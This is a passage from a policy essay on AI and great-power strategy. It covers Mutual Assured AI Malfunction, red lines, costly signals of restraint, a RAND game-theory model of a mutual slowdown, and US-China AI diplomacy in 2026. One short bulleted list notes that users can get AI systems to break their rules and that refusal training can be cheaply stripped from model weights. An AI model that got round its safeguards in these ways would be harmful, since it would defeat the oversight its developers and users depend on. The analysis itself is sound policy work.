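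If another government needs six months to detect the danger, agree on a response and carry it out, it has to begin by month 14, when the rival has automated 70 per cent of its research. No spy could measure that share precisely. If an estimate might be wrong by 15 points in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 55 to 85 per cent, a range that covers six months of the rival's progress.

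The government would also find it easy to put off an attack. In month 11, waiting another month gives the rival about one more month of progress, while attacking now might start a nuclear war, so waiting looks sensible. The same reasoning applies the next month, and by the time it no longer does, the rival may have better AI to defend itself with. The rival's leaders can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe the threat. Critics of MAIM call this problem salami slicing.

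The rival would also have an innocent explanation at every stage. Abecassis points out that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company trying to build a better programming tool also gets a system that is better at AI research. Companies often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. The rival's government might honestly believe that it was not bidding for dominance.

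Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation with full autonomy. In this example, that point comes in month 20, unless they would also count a process in which people still do a few per cent of the work. They accept that lines can be vague and say vagueness is often useful. Laws, for instance, require "reasonable" behaviour without defining it, and people still obey them. States could begin with vague lines and clarify them through continuing talks, or through mild sabotage if the talks failed.

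The legal comparison is weak because two nuclear powers have no court to decide what was reasonable and issue a ruling both must accept. Delaney offers a better example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but that possibility probably makes Russia more cautious. However, both sides can see on radar when an aircraft crosses a border, whereas there is no visible event when a company raises the automated share of its research from 65 to 70 per cent.

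Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can check both more easily, whereas limits closest to the danger are too vague to enforce. But such an early limit would delay many of AI's benefits, and a threat to attack over it might be even harder to believe, since a large data centre is not dangerous in itself.

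An agreement could help with both problems. Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections would let states commit to earlier red lines with more room for error. If the United States and China had both agreed to a limit on computing power, a breach would be visible and would be evidence of bad faith, which would make a response easier to justify. The threat of sabotage would then help to enforce the agreement.

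### Whether announcing the threat makes an attack more likely

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could provoke a frightened state to attack even if nobody had heard of MAIM. A state such as Russia, with little AI of its own, might also start a preventive war if it saw no other way to stop its rivals. They think critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. An agreed escalation ladder would at least give leaders other steps to take before using missiles.

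But a doctrine adds some dangers of its own. Governments that adopted it would prepare attacks, practise them and watch each other for signs of a breakthrough. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how each side might expect its rival to attack if the rival thinks a breakthrough is near, and conclude that it should attack first. The threatened state would also have a strong reason to hide its work, which would leave its rivals with worse intelligence.

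The doctrine also works only on governments that believe superintelligence could be decisive. Delaney therefore says that a supporter of MAIM might favour policies that make China more worried about an American race. China's public plans suggest that its leaders do not yet believe superintelligence could be decisive. An American announcement that superintelligence was worth a war would be one of the most effective ways to convince them.

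By a rough calculation from Delaney's figures, if an announcement raised from 70 to 90 per cent the chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power, and changed nothing else, the chance of sabotage without an American retreat would rise from 17 to about 22 per cent. To cancel this increase, the announcement would also have to raise the chance of an American retreat from 60 to about 69 per cent. It might do so, but a public threat can also make retreat harder, because leaders don't want to seem to give in to blackmail. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the United States would hold back before China attacked, the outcome supporters of MAIM hope for.

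A government that announced such a doctrine today would probably make an attack more likely. The two sides have not agreed where the red lines are, neither can inspect the other's projects, and one seems not to share the fear on which the doctrine depends. The risk could fall if the announcement came with an agreement that both sides could check. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race would probably end in losing control of AI might still accept a greater risk of attack to slow the race down.

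Governments could take some of the proposed steps without threatening anyone. They could develop ways to verify limits on AI, discuss in private which projects would alarm them, and keep large data centres away from military bases. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China go further and formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

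## Whether a leading state can reassure its rivals

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction want to deter a leading state from pulling further ahead, while Patell and Guest want the leader to reassure its rivals so that they are less afraid of falling behind. Under this strategy of restraint, the United States would show credibly that it would not threaten other states' survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", even if it had AI that made this easy. It would still be free to grow richer or defend its allies.

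Private companies build the AI, but the promise would have to come from the government. Patell and Guest expect the government to buy what the companies develop, and think rivals may see little difference between the government and the companies. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers connected AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, with American state power.

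### Why a promise made today may not hold

Rising states have trouble making believable promises because of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why AI would make it worse.

One obstacle to reassurance has been called the power shift problem. A penalty that matters to the United States today may be trivial to a far stronger United States. If Washington deposited a tenth of a year's national output as a guarantee of good behaviour and the economy then grew tenfold, losing the deposit would cost it only 1 per cent of a year's output by then. Foreign disapproval would also matter less, because other countries would have fewer ways to punish a dominant state.

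The other is the type shift problem, which is that intentions can change. Elections replace leaders, and a leader who sincerely rejects domination today may feel differently once it is within reach. Patell and Guest model a rival that fully trusts the present American government but sees a probability p that it will turn aggressive by the time it is dominant. If the rival would lose c in a war and V under a dominant, aggressive America, it attacks when p is greater than c/V. If V is five times c, the rival attacks when p is above 20 per cent.

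The threshold would be far lower for a limited strike than for an all-out nuclear war. The model also assumes that the attack succeeds, which makes attacking look more attractive than it is.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Promises are easy to make, so a state that wants to be believed can take on a burden that makes its promise more convincing. Patell and Guest use a standard classification of these burdens, based on when the state bears them and whether its later behaviour affects them.

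| Signal | When the United States pays | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Research now on making AI systems follow rules about sovereignty |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Funding for that research every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them if it keeps its promise | AI chips housed in a country it doesn't control |

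Sunk costs and installment costs are poor ways for a leading state to reassure its rivals. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would pay up to 120, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so seeing the money spent wouldn't reassure a rival.

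Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they make a government gain less from breaking its promise. In the same example, an aggressive government would keep its promise if breaking it meant losing at least 100. Both kinds of government would make the promise, so the rival still wouldn't know which kind it faced, but the difference would matter less to it.

It is hard to find a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. A law on war powers would at least give Congress an occasion to object, but it would need careful wording. For example, a bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Patell and Guest also want to tighten the rules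 on covert action, which in some circumstances let a president keep most of Congress uninformed.

Chips held abroad would be a more tangible guarantee. The United States could keep using them remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Washington could also add chips as its economy grew, so that the guarantee kept its value. A sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival. The arrangement would also expose American models to theft and put American computing power within easier reach of other enemies, as Amazon's losses in the Gulf suggest. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept anything like this today.

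### Removing the option to dominate

A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible, or at least extremely difficult. If it worked, it would solve the power shift and type shift problems, because a government that later decided to trample its rivals would be unable to.

One example is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest take the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. The locks that prevent anyone from launching a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals rather than the state. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody had removed the restriction and that the United States had no large stock of unrestricted weapons. The weapon would also have to identify who had attacked first, and both sides would have an incentive to fool it.

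A simpler restriction is geofencing, which would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace. The system would need only the missile's location. But a missile geofenced out of Russia couldn't be used to retaliate against Russia, so geofencing suits new weapons better than an existing nuclear deterrent.

The United States could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help trample anyone. Developers already publish model specifications, documents that describe how a system should behave, and could write respect for sovereignty into them. As a signal of intent, this would be fairly easy. As a guarantee, it faces several obstacles:

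- Users can often get AI systems to break their rules, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse requests.
- Rivals would have to believe that the United States had no secret system without the restriction.
- An AI system that designs new materials or medicines could contribute to a weapon without ever being asked for one.
- Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee.

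The last requirement could be dangerous. A restriction that survives every generation of AI would be hard to remove if its designers had made a mistake, and the same technique could lock in much worse principles than sovereignty.

### Whether uncertainty makes restraint easier

Patell and Guest admit these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and American hostility. They think real rivals will be much less certain, so the United States would only need to keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack. If rivals expected to catch up eventually, the restraint would only need to last until they did.

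Simple arithmetic gives some support to the idea that a leading state can reassure its rivals. Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and misuse it against the rival. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, Washington has to persuade it that the chance of misuse is no more than 20 per cent. But suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it. The rival would then hold back even if it put the chance of misuse at 80 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 is 20 per cent.

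This uncertainty may not last. If advances in AI led the rival to put both of the first two chances at 90 per cent, it would hold back only if it put the chance of misuse below about 25 per cent. Measures that had lowered this last estimate from 80 to 50 per cent would have seemed more than adequate for years and then failed during an intelligence explosion.

The measures could also reduce the uncertainty themselves because, as Patell and Guest acknowledge, new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were on the way. Suppose an announcement lowered a rival's estimate that the United States would misuse a decisive advantage from 50 to 35 per cent, but raised its estimate that the United States would gain one from 25 to 40 per cent. The rival's estimate of the overall chance that the United States would gain and misuse such an advantage would rise from 12.5 to 14 per cent.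 Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because a change in procedure is weak evidence of a coming superweapon. That seems right for routine legal reforms, but less so for a presidential speech renouncing world domination.

Early restraint can still be useful. Passing laws and developing verification methods take years, so a government that waited until its rivals were frightened would probably be too late to reassure them.

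### Keeping capabilities balanced

If no state ever gained a decisive advantage, rivals would not have to trust the leader's future intentions. A lasting balance of capabilities would therefore avoid the power shift and type shift problems.

A balance of capability would be hard to maintain during rapid progress. If capability doubled every month, a follower would have to stay within one month of the leader to have at least half its capability. The leader would have to slow down or share its advances, but American export controls aim to hold China back. Patell and Guest mention a proposal to build limits into AI chips, which could help preserve a balance, but the technology might take several years to develop. Helping the follower would also put powerful AI in more hands and make an accident or loss of control more likely.

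Mazarr combines a looser kind of balance with restraint in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society and AI industry harder to damage, for instance by dispersing and defending data centres, improving cyber security and preparing essential services to operate under attack. Mazarr compares this resilience to the secure nuclear forces of the Cold War.

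The promise Mazarr describes would protect the leader's data centres now, while the one Patell and Guest describe would protect the follower from the leader's future power. The two could form a bargain, but an uneven one, because the follower would immediately have to give up its chance to attack and would find out only later whether the leader kept its promise.

Mazarr's case depends on his view that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If so, neither side will suddenly face strategic defeat, and resilience has time to work. But if a few months of self-accelerating research could produce an enormous gap, promises and better-protected power grids would do much less to reassure a rival. Parts of his strategy also conflict, because hiding and dispersing AI facilities protects them but makes the transparency he wants harder to achieve.

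### Agreeing to slow down

A mutual slowdown would make power shift more slowly, giving a declining state less reason to fight, though it would not remove the American lead. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries would have reason to keep to an agreement to slow down.

In the model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate, and one of them is certain to get it first. The winner receives a payoff of A and the loser B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger of accidents, misuse or conflict. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of winning falls to x.

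Accelerating while the other country is cautious therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), minus the cost c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 per cent, the expected gain before subtracting c is 20. The table shows what one country can expect at two levels of danger.

| Choices | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, the rival is cautious | 70 | 50 |
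| It is cautious, the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. When c is 30, a country that expects its rival to be cautious does best to be cautious too, so an agreement can hold. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because it will face the danger either way. The governments therefore need good evidence of what each other is doing, even if they agree that AGI is dangerous.

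A belief in decisive strategic advantage makes cooperation harder in this model, because it raises the value of winning and makes losing look worse. A credible promise from the leader to treat the loser well would make cooperation easier. If the promise raised B from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating would fall from 20 to 10. At a danger of 15, that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where both sides could agree to be cautious.

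Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a probability r that AGI arrives in each one. Until then, a country earns C per round if both are cautious and F if it alone accelerates. If each country sticks to one choice throughout, caution can hold when

[r/(1 − r)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the figures in the c = 10 column, and caution earning 2 more per round than accelerating alone, r must be below about 17 per cent. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets closer. It is also doubtful that caution would earn more in the meantime, since AI companies make money by releasing better models. Cooperation can survive without that advantage as long as AGI remains unlikely in any given round, mutual caution pays better than mutual acceleration, and each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other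 cheats. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

The model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and assess the danger in the same way, which is probably not true of the United States and China. It also gives neither country the option of attacking.

Root does include attacks, and his results are gloomier. In his basic game, the United States and China get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that threaten both countries, and by cooperation he means working together to prevent proliferation. The two studies differ on whether repeated rounds help, but in both, cooperation depends on how much danger the countries share.

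### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May summit produced a framework for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. The phrase suits an effort to avert preventive war, but it covers the whole relationship and commits neither country to any limit on AI.

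The September summit went further. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and promised the next exchange by November, while Beijing called it the AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the name does not mean either government expects AI far beyond human ability.

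The incident channel addresses the danger that one country will mistake an accident for an attack. It doesn't solve the power shift problem, because a stronger United States could stop answering. The dialogue could help a little with the type shift problem, since regular meetings let each side check whether the other's aims have changed. Patell and Guest value diplomacy for this reason, but they don't consider private assurances credible, because a state can give them whether or not it means them.

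Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be the most useful step for a future slowdown, because shared tests might lead both governments to a similar view of the danger. Shared tests might also help with verification, although knowing a rival's test methods is very different from being allowed to inspect its models.

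Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included a pledge to cooperate more on AI and a plan to develop the strategic stability framework, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether this meeting counted as the promised November exchange or whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

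Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. Human control would reduce the risk of an AI system starting a war by mistake, but it would not reassure a rival that feared American dominance, because a human could still order an attack.

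American chip policy was moving the other way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The restrictions are meant to preserve the gap in computing power that could one day frighten Beijing. Trump has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which leaves little room for a verified slowdown.

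In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has about two years left in office. His promise depends on who is president, so the type shift problem should make Beijing doubt it.

### Whether reassurance gives away an advantage

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would itself benefit from restraint, though many Americans would object to giving up power to make adversaries feel safer. A preventive war with China would be extremely costly even if the United States won, so avoiding one could be worth more than keeping the ability to overpower China. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to make the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

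This is a good answer when the United States gives up only an option it does not want to use. It would give up little by passing a law that requires consultation with Congress. The answer is weaker for a guarantee so broad that it prevents AI from helping with useful science, or for one that leaves a large stock of chips under foreign control. It also assumes that the risk of preventive war is high enough to justify such concessions, which is uncertain if RAND is right that preventive war is unlikely.

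A unilateral promise could also leave the United States exposed if China took the lead without making the same promise. Patell and Guest suggest that later work explore joint restraint by several countries, which might allow stronger measures. They also warn that once Washington showed it could make binding promises about AI, adversaries might press it for others unrelated to their survival.
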